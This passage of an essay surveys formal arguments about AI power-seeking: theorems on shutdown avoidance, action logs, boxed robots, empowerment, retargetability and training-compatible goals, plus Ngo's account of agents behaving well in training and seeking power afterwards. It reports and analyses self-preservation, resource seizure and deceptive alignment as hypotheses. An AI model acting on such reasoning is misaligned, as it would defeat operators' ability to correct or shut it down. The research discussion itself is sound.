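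Gallow had warned that such results can be empty. If we define power as an ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, power is bound to be useful, but so is anything else that might help and has no drawbacks, even birthday candles. Tarsney agrees that some of his proofs are elementary, but points out that they also apply to agents that must give something up for power. If more power gives an agent a strictly better prospect, it will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it. He concedes that real options rarely meet the first two definitions, since most choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

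### When options can't be ranked

Tarsney proves that no measure can both rank every pair of positions by power and identify which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His example allows any number of outcomes, so take ten. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

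Suppose the agent is easy to please and gives one outcome a value of 0 and the other nine a value of 1. In the first position, it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1. In the second, the bad outcome still has a probability of at least 1/12, so the agent can get at most 11/12. Now suppose the agent is hard to please and gives one outcome a value of 1 and the rest 0. It has a 1/9 chance of the good outcome in the first position and a 1/4 chance in the second.

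Every goal in the first agent's orbit favours the first position, and every goal in the second agent's orbit favours the second. Exchanging values between outcomes can't turn an easy-to-please agent into a hard-to-please one. Which position a random agent will probably choose therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is, and we can't learn this by counting within orbits. In Tarsney's terms, one agent wants the power to prevent a few disasters, and the other to bring about a few successes.

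Absolute power is different because it would satisfy both agents. Tarsney defines it as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position can be better for any goal. It is almost certainly unattainable, but near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive because expected utility changes smoothly with the lotteries available. If future AI agents have a good chance of getting near-absolute power, how to rank lesser positions matters much less. But if they live in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful individuals have rivals, we may learn little about them from instrumental convergence.

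An agent also has to consider what it would lose if an attempt to seize power failed. Suppose an attempt at near-absolute power succeeds with probability q. Success gets the agent its best outcome, worth 1, and failure gets it the worst, worth 0. If the agent expects an outcome worth v without the attempt, it should try only when q is greater than v. An agent that already expects 0.9 needs more than a 90 per cent chance of success, while one that expects 0.1 needs more than 10 per cent. Designers could therefore make seizing power less attractive by giving an agent goals it can largely achieve without doing so.

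### Replies to the sceptics

Tarsney offers defenders several replies. An agent might dislike seeking power in itself, as Thorstad dislikes robbing banks. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, Tarsney thinks it natural to suppose that the agent is just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so the general tendency may survive. This reply works only if we are completely ignorant of the agent's preferences. Developers who deliberately train a system to respect people's control have at least some reason to expect it to dislike seeking power.

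Tarsney also thinks that gaining power will often mean taking it from others. As an exception, he imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so polite that each would accept any toppings another suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it. This helps to connect keeping options open with disempowering people, though he leaves it to future research to establish exactly when the connection holds.

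Tarsney's strongest reply is that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow's distinction between "more likely" and "likely" matters less if a modest probability is already alarming, and Carlsmith's own estimates were well below one half. But neither the theorems nor Tarsney's definitions establish a 50 per cent chance for real systems, and Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of real systems as random or nearly random.

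Tarsney does conclude that if agents with most possible goals would pursue power, and if it is hard to be sure what goals training has produced, developers shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that a new system won't pursue it. He considers the second condition unsettled, because it is still unclear how hard it will be to train out the tendency to pursue power.

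## First point of dispute: can influence be lost when everything is recorded?

Tarsney's argument that survival brings power relies on a dead agent having only one lottery available. A complete action log removes that limit, because a switched-off agent can still choose what the log records. Turner and Ofer disagree about whether such an agent has lost its influence and whether anything in our world resembles the log.

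### What the complete log adds

The complete log has two effects that are easy to confuse. It makes every state record the past, so paths in the state graph never meet. It also means the agent's choices still make a difference after shutdown. The tie between staying on and being off depends on both effects.

Suppose the log stops at shutdown. The states still record everything the agent did while it was running, but its later presses change nothing, so the off side has a single ending. Now suppose there is no log, but after shutdown the left button turns a lamp on and the right button turns it off. The agent's choices still make a difference, yet only the last press shows in the final state. The off side then has two endings, however many presses the agent makes. For k = 10, the cases compare as follows:

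| Do states record the past? | Effect of presses after shutdown | Endings when off | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | none | 1 | 1024/1025, about 99.9% |
| No | switch a lamp | 2 | 1024/1026, about 99.8% |
| Until shutdown | none | 1 | 1024/1025, about 99.9% |
| Always | add to the log | 1,024 | 1/2 |

### Postponing shutdown and avoiding it

When the log stops at shutdown, the state graph is still a tree, but it is uneven because only the side where the agent stays on keeps branching. The probability that staying on is best returns to 2^k/(2^k + 1). Ofer concedes this, and in the comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* he added that research on environments where an agent can lose its influence may be very useful.

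A stopped log does change the result if shutdown can come at different times. Suppose the agent can accept shutdown before any of its k choices, not just at the start. "Off after left-right" and "off after right-left" are now different endings, because the log preserves what came before. In total there are

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1

endings in which the agent is off, and 2^k in which it stays on throughout. With k = 10 and independent rewards, staying on throughout is best with probability 1024/2047, barely more than half. Without the log, all the off endings would merge into one and the probability would be 1024/1025.

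But accepting shutdown at the first opportunity is best for only one goal in 2,047. Most goals therefore favour postponing shutdown, while only about half favour avoiding it altogether. Either is a problem for operators who want to switch the agent off now.

An agent can also give up its influence gradually. Ofer described a chain of states that ends in shutdown, where most goals favour moving on even though staying preserves more POWER. Suppose the chain has five states and the agent can stay in any of them or move to the next. When γ is close to 1, POWER falls from 5/6 in the first state to 4/5 in the second. But the first state has the highest reward for only one goal in five, so the other four favour leaving it. Only one goal in five favours going all the way to shutdown. The agent will probably avoid losing all its influence, but it will accept many partial losses to reach the state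 it prefers.

### The camera, the box and the agent's own computer

Turner objected that Ofer's security camera can no longer log the robot's actions once the robot is destroyed, whereas the log Ofer first described somehow keeps recording an agent's choices after the agent no longer exists.

After the robot is destroyed, all its actions have the same effect, so the recording gets longer but shows the same wreck whichever action the modeller enters. The graph forks while the robot works and continues as a single line once it is destroyed, so most goals favour keeping the robot intact. This agrees with the ordinary judgement that a destroyed robot has lost its power.

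Ofer then changed the example so that the robot survives in a sealed box. It can still move its arms, and something records every movement, but it can't affect anything outside. Ofer considered this functionally equivalent to being dead, provided the box is a small enough part of the environment. The graph now branches evenly, so the robot has lost no power by the formal count, even though most people would consider it almost powerless.

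Losing influence does not lower the count of reachable states, because the count is at its maximum either way. In a deterministic world with b actions at each step, t steps can lead to at most b^t different states. If every movement leaves a trace, a robot rearranging a city and a robot waving its arms in a box both reach that limit, so the first robot's extra influence over the city cannot raise its total.

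A defender of the formal result can say that the boxed robot controls a great deal inside the box, and that some goals are about what happens there. People who call the robot powerless assume that its goal concerns the world outside. If we count only differences outside the box, the boxed robot has one possible ending, while a free robot with k two-way choices can have up to 2^k.

The box resembles some ordinary ways of containing a computer system. Suppose operators cut a chatbot off from the internet and save its output on a disk that nobody reads. The chatbot loses nearly all its influence on people, but it can still produce as many different texts as before. If goals may depend on every detail of the disk, the theorems give no reason to expect most goals to favour escaping, but they do give a reason to expect most to favour avoiding deletion, because a deleted chatbot can't produce any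 more text.

Ofer left the agent's own computer out of his world of atoms, which avoided a different difficulty. An MDP has actions in every state, but a computer that is off doesn't choose any. Turner agreed that this complicates matters, but was fairly confident that POWER would give sensible results once someone modelled the situation properly.

One natural model treats all actions as equivalent while the computer is off, so the graph stops branching at shutdown and starts branching again if somebody restarts the machine. In this model, states from which the agent can prevent shutdown tend to have more POWER. Ofer called this point interesting and said he had not considered it.

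This model also covers temporary shutdown. Suppose the computer stays off while d of the agent's k choices go by, and that the states record everything it does while running. A pause leaves 2^(k−d) endings, so the probability that avoiding it is best is

2^k/(2^k + 2^(k−d)) = 2^d/(2^d + 1).

The share of goals that favour avoiding a pause is 2/3 if the agent would miss one choice and 1024/1025 if it would miss ten. But the agent may lose very little by pausing. With k = 20, rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a pause of ten choices, the average reward of the best available ending falls by less than a thousandth. A small penalty for resisting would therefore change the decision for most goals, even though nearly all of them favour avoiding the pause. People would ordinarily also see a short pause as a minor loss, so POWER fits ordinary judgement better here than the share of goals does.

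Many models leave out the computer the agent runs on. Turner acknowledges that the machine running Pac-Man could fail, but he doesn't think such events are worth modelling over the time it takes to train an agent. That is reasonable for a video game, but if a system runs for years among people who can unplug it, the same omission would leave out the unplugging, which is the event in dispute.

### Does the physical world keep a record?

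Ofer's suggestion that a realistic environment could record an agent's whole history relied partly on time-reversible dynamics, such as those of classical mechanics. Given the exact position and velocity of every particle in a closed system, we can calculate its past as well as its future. If somebody burns a letter, the smoke, ash and escaping heat together still contain enough information to work out what it said, although nobody could do so in practice.

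Reversibility preserves differences between histories, but it doesn't create new ones. Suppose an agent could have reached shutdown by any of 1,000 routes. In a reversible world, these routes lead to 1,000 different states at shutdown, and there are still exactly 1,000 possible states a year later unless someone or something makes a further choice. The agent makes none, because its computer is off. Reversible physics therefore produces the log that stops at shutdown, and so an uneven tree. It produces the complete log only if the agent keeps acting, as the boxed robot does.

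If the world is deterministic and contains the agent's computer, the computer's state determines what the agent does, so the world follows a single path. The forks in the state graph represent what would happen if the agent's program chose differently. We can ask what would happen only while the program is running, because a stopped program makes no choices.

Turner's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary shutdown. Ofer's world of atoms is an exception only because its strings of text keep appearing whatever happens to any machine. Ofer's examples remain a problem when an agent loses influence without being shut down, because a complete physical record can keep its tree structure even while the agent's plans fail or people lock the agent away.

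Turner stressed how much depends on the environment. He imagined a universe in two halves that can't interact, with people in one and an AI system in the other. The system's utility is the sum of its utility from each half. If it considers only what its actions cause, it has no reason to seek power over the people, even if its goal is badly misaligned, because nothing it does can affect their half. It could still lose influence over its own half, for instance by destroying itself. In Ofer's world of atoms, the agent can affect people, but they can't take away its actions. In our world, people and the machines they build can affect each other.

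### Records the agent cannot see

Turner accepts that reversible dynamics can remove instrumental convergence when the agent sees the full state and its goal may depend on all of it. He argues that reversibility is no longer enough when the agent sees only part of the state, because information can exist without the agent being able to observe it. For example, the smoke from a burnt letter may preserve the letter's contents, but a camera pointed at the fireplace won't reveal them.

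His argument concerns goals that assign value to what the agent observes. If an agent's input goes blank at shutdown, it sees the same blank input from then on, even though the surrounding atoms may still differ depending on what it did earlier. If it stays on, it can choose among many sequences of observations, as in the pixel-flipping world, so the tendency to favour keeping power returns. For the boxed robot, the result depends on what it can sense. If it can feel its arms move, its observations record its actions. If it is numb and in the dark, every sequence of movements gives it the same experience.

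Limited senses alone do not produce this result, because an agent can plan for things it will never see, as people do when they write wills. Suppose the agent knows how the log works and how the world begins. It can then predict that pressing left and then right will write "left-right" in the log, even if it never reads the entry. If the logs "left-right" and "right-left" can have different values under its goal, both endings count and the tie comes back. Turner's conclusion therefore requires the goal itself to depend only on what the agent observes.

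A commenter on Turner's post suspected that any count of goals becomes fragile when reward depends on things the agent's sensors don't register, and expected this to be the usual case in practice. Turner didn't follow the objection and asked for a concrete example. The sales chatbot could be one. A company might calculate its reward from payments that reach the bank weeks later, although the chatbot sees only text. The chatbot's observations would then be a poor guide to which endings its goal values differently. A goal based on payments gives many different conversations the same value, and may give identical conversations different values if one customer pays and another doesn't.

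Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the real world is not fully observable and base the tendency to seek power on retargetability instead. Their theorem does not require the agent to see the whole state, but anyone applying it must still decide which outcomes to compare. If the decision-maker can be retargeted towards each version of a log after shutdown, those versions count as outcomes too.

### Merging states that differ only in the record

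One way to deal with an idle log is to ignore it, so that states differing only in the log count as one. Treating several states as one is called state abstraction, and a standard test for when this is safe is bisimulation. Two states pass if they have the same reward and each action leads from both, with the same probabilities, to states that we also treat as one.

If a goal's rewards don't depend on the log, all 1,024 versions of Off pass the test, so we can merge them into a single state without changing which policies are optimal. If a goal gives "off, left-right" a higher reward than "off, right-left", those two states fail the test.

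Leaving rewards out of the test to avoid this dependence on the goal would make all the states equivalent if every action is available in every state. Each action would lead from the merged state back to itself, so Off, Candy and Chocolate would be indistinguishable. Somebody therefore has to specify which differences matter before bisimulation can remove the rest. A commenter proposed requiring an abstraction of this general kind, but Turner saw no need for it because he thought the agent's sensors and actions already determined the model.

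Turner and colleagues' example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it shows how much can depend on merging. They suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because doing so reduces the robot's options. Ofer objected that if the robot's goal doesn't involve the vase, the robot has no reason to avoid breaking it.

Suppose the robot can settle in any of m places, and each state records only its position and whether the vase is intact. If the robot leaves the vase alone for now, it can still reach 2m endings, since it can always break the vase later, but breaking it leaves only m. With independent rewards and γ = 1, half of all goals have their best ending among those with an intact vase, so they favour leaving it alone. For the other half, breaking it now and breaking it later are equally good, so no goal favours breaking it immediately.

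If we treat a broken vase and an intact one as the same state, as Ofer's indifferent goals allow, the two choices are equally good for every goal. If we instead give the robot a complete log of its actions, breaking the vase at the first step and breaking it at the second lead to different endings. In an evenly branching tree, as many goals then favour breaking the vase at once as favour any other first move, even though the vase and the robot are the same in all three models.

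Chance makes exact merging harder. Two states fail the test if the same action has even a slightly different probability of leading to a given merged state from one than from the other.

### Empowerment and unreliable logs

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure that counts only the differences an agent can both produce and detect with its sensors. Turner and colleagues define it as the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can bring about.

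In the switch-off example with k = 10, an agent that stays on can bring about 1,024 endings. If its sensors can distinguish them all, its empowerment over ten steps is 10 bits. A switched-off agent has one ending and an empowerment of 0. Adding a complete log raises the switched-off agent's empowerment to 10 bits if its sensors can read the log, and otherwise leaves it at 0. Calculating empowerment requires a decision about what the sensors report, but not about which goals to count.

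Empowerment also handles unreliable records. Suppose the agent makes just one two-way choice, so staying on gives it two certain endings and an empowerment of 1 bit. If it is off, the log sometimes records the wrong button. With independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the results are:

| Chance that the log records the right button | Empowerment when off | Probability that staying on is best |
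|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 50% |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | about 55% |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | about 61% |
| 50% | 0 bits | about 71% |

The last row has as many final states as the first, but the agent's choice has no effect on which one it reaches. Staying on is best for even more goals there than in the candy game, where it was best for two-thirds of them. This is because being off now gives the agent the average of two rewards, which is seldom very high, while staying on gives it the higher of two.

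Turner and colleagues don't think empowerment is a good substitute for POWER in an MDP. In one of their examples, two agents have the same empowerment at every distance into the future, although one has more control. It is as if each agent could have either of two lunches and either of two dinners, but one agent's choice of lunch also settled its dinner. Each can bring about two different states at dinner time, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. But only the agent with separate choices can always combine its favourite lunch with its favourite dinner.

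If the state at dinner also shows what the agent had for lunch, the agent with separate choices can reach four states, while the other can still reach only two. Their empowerment is then 2 bits and 1 bit, so recording more of the past can show differences in control instead of hiding them. Turner and colleagues suggest a similar fix to the measure, which is to calculate how much the agent's actions reveal about the whole sequence of states instead of a single later one.

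There is also some evidence that empowerment tracks what people mean by power over others. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work on games in which agents that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved like adversaries, while agents that maximised it were helpful. But the boxed robot shows that measured empowerment still depends on the choice of sensors. If the robot chooses between two movements ten times and can feel each movement, it has 10 bits of empowerment, the same as a free robot making ten such choices, but it has none if we measure only what happens outside the box.

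## Second point of dispute: which goals, and in what kind of agent?

The boxed robot keeps its influence only if its goal concerns its own movements. The tie between staying on and being off also depends on goals that give different values to useless button presses, so it matters how likely an AI system is to have such a goal. Ofer hoped to settle this by favouring simple goals. Other researchers looked at the goals that developers can specify or that training can produce, and some dropped the assumption that the agent maximises anything.

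### Does simplicity remove the log?

A common way to favour simple goals is to halve a goal's weight for every extra bit in its description. "Earn as much money as possible" then gets far more weight than a goal that assigns unrelated numbers to thousands of log entries. Ofer argued that a goal that takes n actions into account needs at least n bits, so very few of the goals that depend on the log are simple.

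How much this helps depends on the share of weight given to goals that ignore the log. In the earlier mixture with k = 10, staying on was best with a probability of about 95 per cent when that share was nine-tenths, but the probability falls to 55 per cent when the share is one-tenth.

Turner had objected that simple goals can mention the log too, and this matters under the halving rule. A goal that rewards one particular sequence of n presses has only 1/2^n of the weight of the phrase "reward this sequence", but there are 2^n such sequences, so these goals together have as much weight as the phrase, however long the sequences are. If the left button accepts shutdown, though, half of the sequences begin with left and half with right, so as a group these goals weaken the tendency to stay on but don't reverse it.

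Turner also rejected Ofer's comparison of the log with other tiny parts of the world. What matters, he said, is that a logged state divides cleanly into a record of actions and everything else. But this division can also work in Ofer's favour. Suppose we enlarge the small log bonus from the earlier example, so that a goal adds a value between 0 and 1 for the original ending and an independent one between 0 and b for the log entry. For k = 10, the results are:

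| Largest value the log entry can add (b) | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 99.6% |
| 1 | about 96% |
| 10 | about 89% |
| 100 | about 70% |

Even a log that counts for as much as the rest of the world barely weakens the tendency to favour staying on, if the goal adds their values together. An agent that stays on can look for a good ending with a good log entry, while a switched-off agent can choose only the entry. An exact tie between staying on and being off requires goals that give being off no value apart from the log.

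A deeper difficulty with simplicity is that the length of a description depends on the language. The sales goal is short in a language about customers and money but enormously long in the language of Turner's world of slots.

Changing the language normally changes description lengths by no more than the length of a translation program. But here that program would have to include the laws of physics and the starting position of every atom. Ofer's weighting therefore assumes that AI systems get their goals in a language closer to ours than to the language of slots. This is plausible for goals that people write down, but less certain for goals that a neural network learns.

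### Goals built from features

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted for a similar reason that we can learn much from random goals. He suspected that goals drawn uniformly from all utility functions over complete histories of the universe might not produce instrumental convergence. Turner shared this intuition but replied that reward functions are a much narrower class. Their rewards usually add up over time and depend on what the agent observes. Nobody can grade every possible history separately, so a reward function has to give reward for a few things wherever they occur. A method that earns reward once will often earn it again, which gives the agent a reason to stay safe and keep using it.

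In 2022, Turner worked out what happens to the swapping proof when goals have this kind of structure. In Pac-Man, the player gets points for eating dots. Swapping the rewards of individual states at random produces a goal that values one screen highly and a nearly identical screen hardly at all, with no rule to explain the difference. Few developers would specify such a goal. Turner therefore let the reward depend only on certain features of a state, and swapped the features' weights instead of the states' rewards.

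His example is a small map where an agent can settle in one of two places on the left, both marked with a triangle, or one of three on the right, each marked with a circle or a star. If each place has an independent reward, going right is best for 3/5 of goals. If only the shape matters, going right is best for 2/3 of goals, because two of the three shapes are on the right. Ignoring some differences between states makes the tendency stronger here.

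The tendency to keep power can be much weaker when goals depend on only a few features of the outcome. If a goal depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, there are just two features, one for each, so survival has no advantage. The number of endings therefore matters less than the number of features that the agent can obtain only by staying alive.

The proof fails for some features. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). If both weights are negative, the agent goes left, and swapping the weights doesn't change this because both are still negative. The swap therefore can't pair this goal with one that favours going right.

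Signs matter in the same way for goals about resources. Turner imagined training an agent to play the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, a capable agent learns to gather that resource and try to avoid defeat. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away, and after that losing doesn't affect its reward. If all the weights are zero, training changes nothing and the untrained agent soon loses. If there are m resources and each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that at least one is positive is 1 − 1/2^m, which is 3/4 for two resources and 15/16 for four.

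Turner admitted that this analysis mostly confirmed what people could have worked out without any theorems. It is useful because it shows more generally that the swapping proof works for a restricted set of plausible goals if the set also contains the swapped version of every goal in it that favours the smaller group of options. If developers can't specify goals about useless button presses, the swaps that produced the tie in the logged example lead to goals outside the set. The tendency to favour keeping power can then return, even though the log is still part of the state.

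### When an agent is indifferent to a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already restricted goals in another way in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (announced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *New paper*, 2015). They wanted to formalize Omohundro's argument that even a harmless goal could have harmful side effects. In their model of a universe divided into regions, an agent that is indifferent to a region will drain that region's resources if it can gain more by using them elsewhere.

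Agents in the model can also trade. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI blog*, agents cooperate only as long as cooperation gains them more than taking resources by force or other means. Suppose people own ten units of a resource and will give the agent six in return for something it can make without using up any resources. If seizing all ten would use up five units, the agent gains six by trading and only five by force, so it trades. If seizing them would use up only one unit, it gains nine by force, so it stops trading.

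This result applies to any goal with the right structure, so it does not depend on how common such goals are. A goal drawn at random would almost never be indifferent to a whole region, because it would give each arrangement of that region a different value. Indifference is more typical of the narrow goals people write down.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent will have reason to reshape the space people occupy unless its utility function gives intrinsic value to what happens there. Even then, people are protected only if the agent values something close to the way they want to live. If it values N possible arrangements of the region independently, the present one has only a 1/N chance of being its favourite.

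We can conclude much more about resources from the model than from the shutdown theorems, because the model assumes more. The agent must be able to move resources freely, and it must value each region separately. A person who wants a river to flow through two countries doesn't value them separately, and neither does a company whose reputation in one market affects its sales in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore explain why indifference is dangerous in a capable agent, but a forecast would also need evidence that AI systems are indifferent to people.

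### Agents that do not maximise

All these arguments assume that the agent finds the best plan for its goal. Turner and Tadepalli replace this assumption with retargetability. They describe a decision procedure by the probability f(A | θ) that it chooses something from a set A when its parameter is θ. The parameter could be a reward function or any other setting that we can rearrange.

The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is an exchange φ that reverses its preference whenever it favours A:

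if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ).

The earlier bound of n/(n + 1) applies if n such exchanges lead to different parameters and every new parameter belongs to the set under consideration. The proof does not require the procedure to choose well.

One of their examples is a Pac-Man player controlled by a number from 1 to 6. It dies only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings lead to survival, although the player isn't maximising anything. This player is retargetable because changing the number from 1 to any other makes it survive, whereas a player that always walks into the ghost is not, because changing the number makes no difference.

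Turner also applied the idea to satisficers, which choose at random among the plans that meet some standard. In the switch-off example, suppose the agent chooses at random among the endings with a reward above 0.8, or among all the endings if none is that good. If the rewards are independent, this rule gives each of the 1,025 endings the same chance, so the agent chooses Off with probability 1/1025, the same as an agent that always chooses the best ending. Satisficing therefore doesn't remove the tendency to keep power if the agent chooses at random among good enough plans.

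### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the theorem with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player starts on a platform and can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Long stretches without reward make the game hard for learning algorithms.

They begin with an agent that takes whichever first action has the highest reward. If it goes down, swapping the reward for going down with the reward for any of the other four actions makes it take that action instead. In at least four-fifths of every orbit, leaving out ties, the agent therefore does something other than go down. They show the same bound holds for a simple learner that tries out actions and then repeats the one that seemed best.

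Now suppose the player will die unless it goes down the ladder. For most settings, the agent that chooses by action still does something else and dies. An agent that chooses by long-run outcome tends to go down, because survival makes many more outcomes available. Both agents are retargetable, one over actions and the other over long-run outcomes, so they tend to make opposite choices. A preference for particular actions can make an agent harmless for the same reason that an action log removes the tendency to survive. Turner and Tadepalli consider such agents less worrying but less useful in practice.

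Another example is an agent that chooses which screen to be looking at after 1,000 steps. It can reach far more screens by leaving the first room, because it can then see other rooms and hold more combinations of items. If n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down, then in every orbit at least n times as many goals favour leaving as favour staying. If a million screens required leaving and a thousand didn't, leaving would be best for at least 1,000 goals out of every 1,001.

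A real training algorithm might never discover those screens. DQN, a deep learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room. We can't retarget it to another room by changing the rewards there, since it never receives them. Turner and Tadepalli then imagine a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms, with a reward that gives a different positive weight to each kind of item. The first room contains a key, and one of the others contains a sword. They argue that if the algorithm trains an agent to stay for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and that swapping the two weights makes it train an agent that leaves.

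The paper's list of possible inventories also includes a sword and a key together, so an agent that reliably maximised its reward would leave whichever item was worth more. The swap matters only for algorithms that sometimes settle for a single item, which fits the paper's aim of going beyond perfect agents.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this case that better learning algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, because people value algorithms that can learn many tasks. They expect sufficiently capable training methods to produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward function. They argue that the agents of 2022 failed to resist shutdown because they could not learn such complicated behaviour, rather than because resisting had no benefit for them.

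This reasoning links usefulness to retargetability, but retargetability alone doesn't make an agent tend to seek power. Developers can retarget an agent from translating to summarising, or to many other tasks that never require it to resist anyone. The theorem applies if they can also retarget it from outcomes that allow shutdown to a larger set of outcomes that don't, and if they are about equally likely to choose each of the resulting settings. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results do not prove that people will build power-seeking agents.

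### What training leaves undecided

Developers choose a reward function for a purpose, and training then shapes the agent further. Thorstad complained that the theorems leave out almost everything designers do. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for some of this. They start with a trained agent and ask which goals are compatible with its behaviour so far.

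Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are optimal. One of their examples is CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both in the set. The two goals can be told apart only in a new level where the coin is somewhere else.

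The agent then enters a new state where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal, and that training picked this goal at random from the compatible set. They also assume that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training. Training therefore doesn't fix the rewards of the states ahead, and swapping those rewards gives another goal in the set.

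Suppose shutdown is best under one of these goals. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, one the agent can keep revisiting. The agent collects the reward in the shutdown state only once, but it can collect the reward in the recurrent state repeatedly. If the discounted number of visits to the recurrent state exceeds 1, avoiding shutdown is better after the swap. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

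The number of states that qualify depends on the discount factor. If the agent needs five steps to reach a state and then stays there, its discounted number of visits is γ⁴/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.72. As γ approaches 1, every reachable recurrent state qualifies.

The bound can be far below the true share. Suppose there is one recurrent state, the agent reaches it in a single step, γ is 0.99, and rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Settling there is worth 100 times the reward of a single visit, so shutdown is better only if its reward is more than 100 times as high, which happens for one goal in 200. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best for 99.5 per cent of goals, though the bound guarantees only half.

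Most of that margin comes from the assumption that no reward is negative. If rewards are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the recurrent state is as likely to give a lasting penalty as a lasting reward, and shutdown is best half the time. The swap can also fail. If shutdown has a reward of −1 and the recurrent state has −2, the agent prefers shutdown both before and after the exchange, because even a small penalty adds up when it is repeated. Shutdown is still rarely best when the agent has many alternatives. With ten recurrent states, all reachable in one step, it is best for only about one goal in 1,000, because nearly all ten would need negative rewards.

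The proof is also most secure when the agent could not have reached the new states during training. If it could have reached them but never did, moving a high reward to one of them might make going there the best choice. The swapped goal would then no longer explain why the agent behaved as it did.

The result also depends on describing shutdown as a single terminal state. Training does not constrain goals about unvisited states, and these could include goals about log entries written after shutdown. If the agent could keep writing such entries and they gave it as many options as staying on, the original tie would return. Looking only at goals compatible with training therefore doesn't solve Ofer's problem. It would help if training also taught the agent to ignore unread records, but choosing a goal at random from the compatible set does not assume this.

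### Random goals and learned goals

Turner disputed the assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random. He pointed to a neural network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese, which during training was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. Many goals compatible with that training would send the mouse elsewhere in a new maze, such as to the bottom left. But the mouse tended to go to the top right and sometimes to the cheese, much as Turner had predicted from the rewards the network received in training. This behaviour would have been very unlikely if training had picked a compatible goal at random.

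Krakovna agreed that we can't predict a network's general behaviour from the compatible set, but replied that we might still be able to predict power-seeking, because many goals share that tendency even if they have little else in common. Motivations of the kind Turner described might also lead to some power-seeking. She added that the work assumed ordinary reinforcement learning and was not meant to cover language models.

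Turner accepted that power-seeking follows from the assumptions but questioned whether they are likely to be true, and his example supports his doubt. If training strongly favours a few goals, the other goals in the compatible set hardly matter, even if nearly all of them would give the agent reason to avoid shutdown. One of the favoured goals might be "do what the operators ask", in which case the agent would accept shutdown when asked.

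Another commenter defended the use of reward functions, arguing that an agent can behave as if it maximised one even if nothing inside it represents one, just as a moving object has momentum whether or not anybody has labelled it. Turner replied that we can nearly always find a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour after the fact, and that the test is whether assuming one lets us predict the behaviour in advance.

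Ngo and his co-authors argue from learned goals without assuming that they are random. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), they consider agents that have developed misaligned goals of broad scope, meaning ones that reach well beyond the immediate task. Such an agent would behave well during training if it expected supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce the goals that led to it. Once the agent noticed training was over, it would seek power more openly.

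In this argument, training itself helps produce power-seeking, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's argument requires only that training leave the relevant rewards undetermined. This argument also assumes more about the agent, which must already have a misaligned goal, understand that people are supervising it, and plan beyond the end of training. If training produces an agent that follows rules or habits, the argument doesn't apply, however many reward functions favour keeping power.

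### Turner's change of mind

Ngo had raised that possibility in his earlier exchange with Turner. He suggested that neural networks might easily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan towards outcomes. He thought a randomly initialised network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck before it formed any goals. He also thought optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, because an optimal policy for a complex world is more like an impossibly large cheat sheet than like skill.

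Turner defended them at the time as a useful simplification, like a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere. He said we can't predict which opening the chess champion Garry Kasparov will choose, but we can be confident that he won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, he argued, if for most goals some option is better than shutdown, a highly intelligent agent should notice this even if its policy isn't the best one. Ngo answered that the simplification described a different phenomenon.

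Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful. In May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He added related warnings to his work about features and about goals over histories, saying he now considered it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals.

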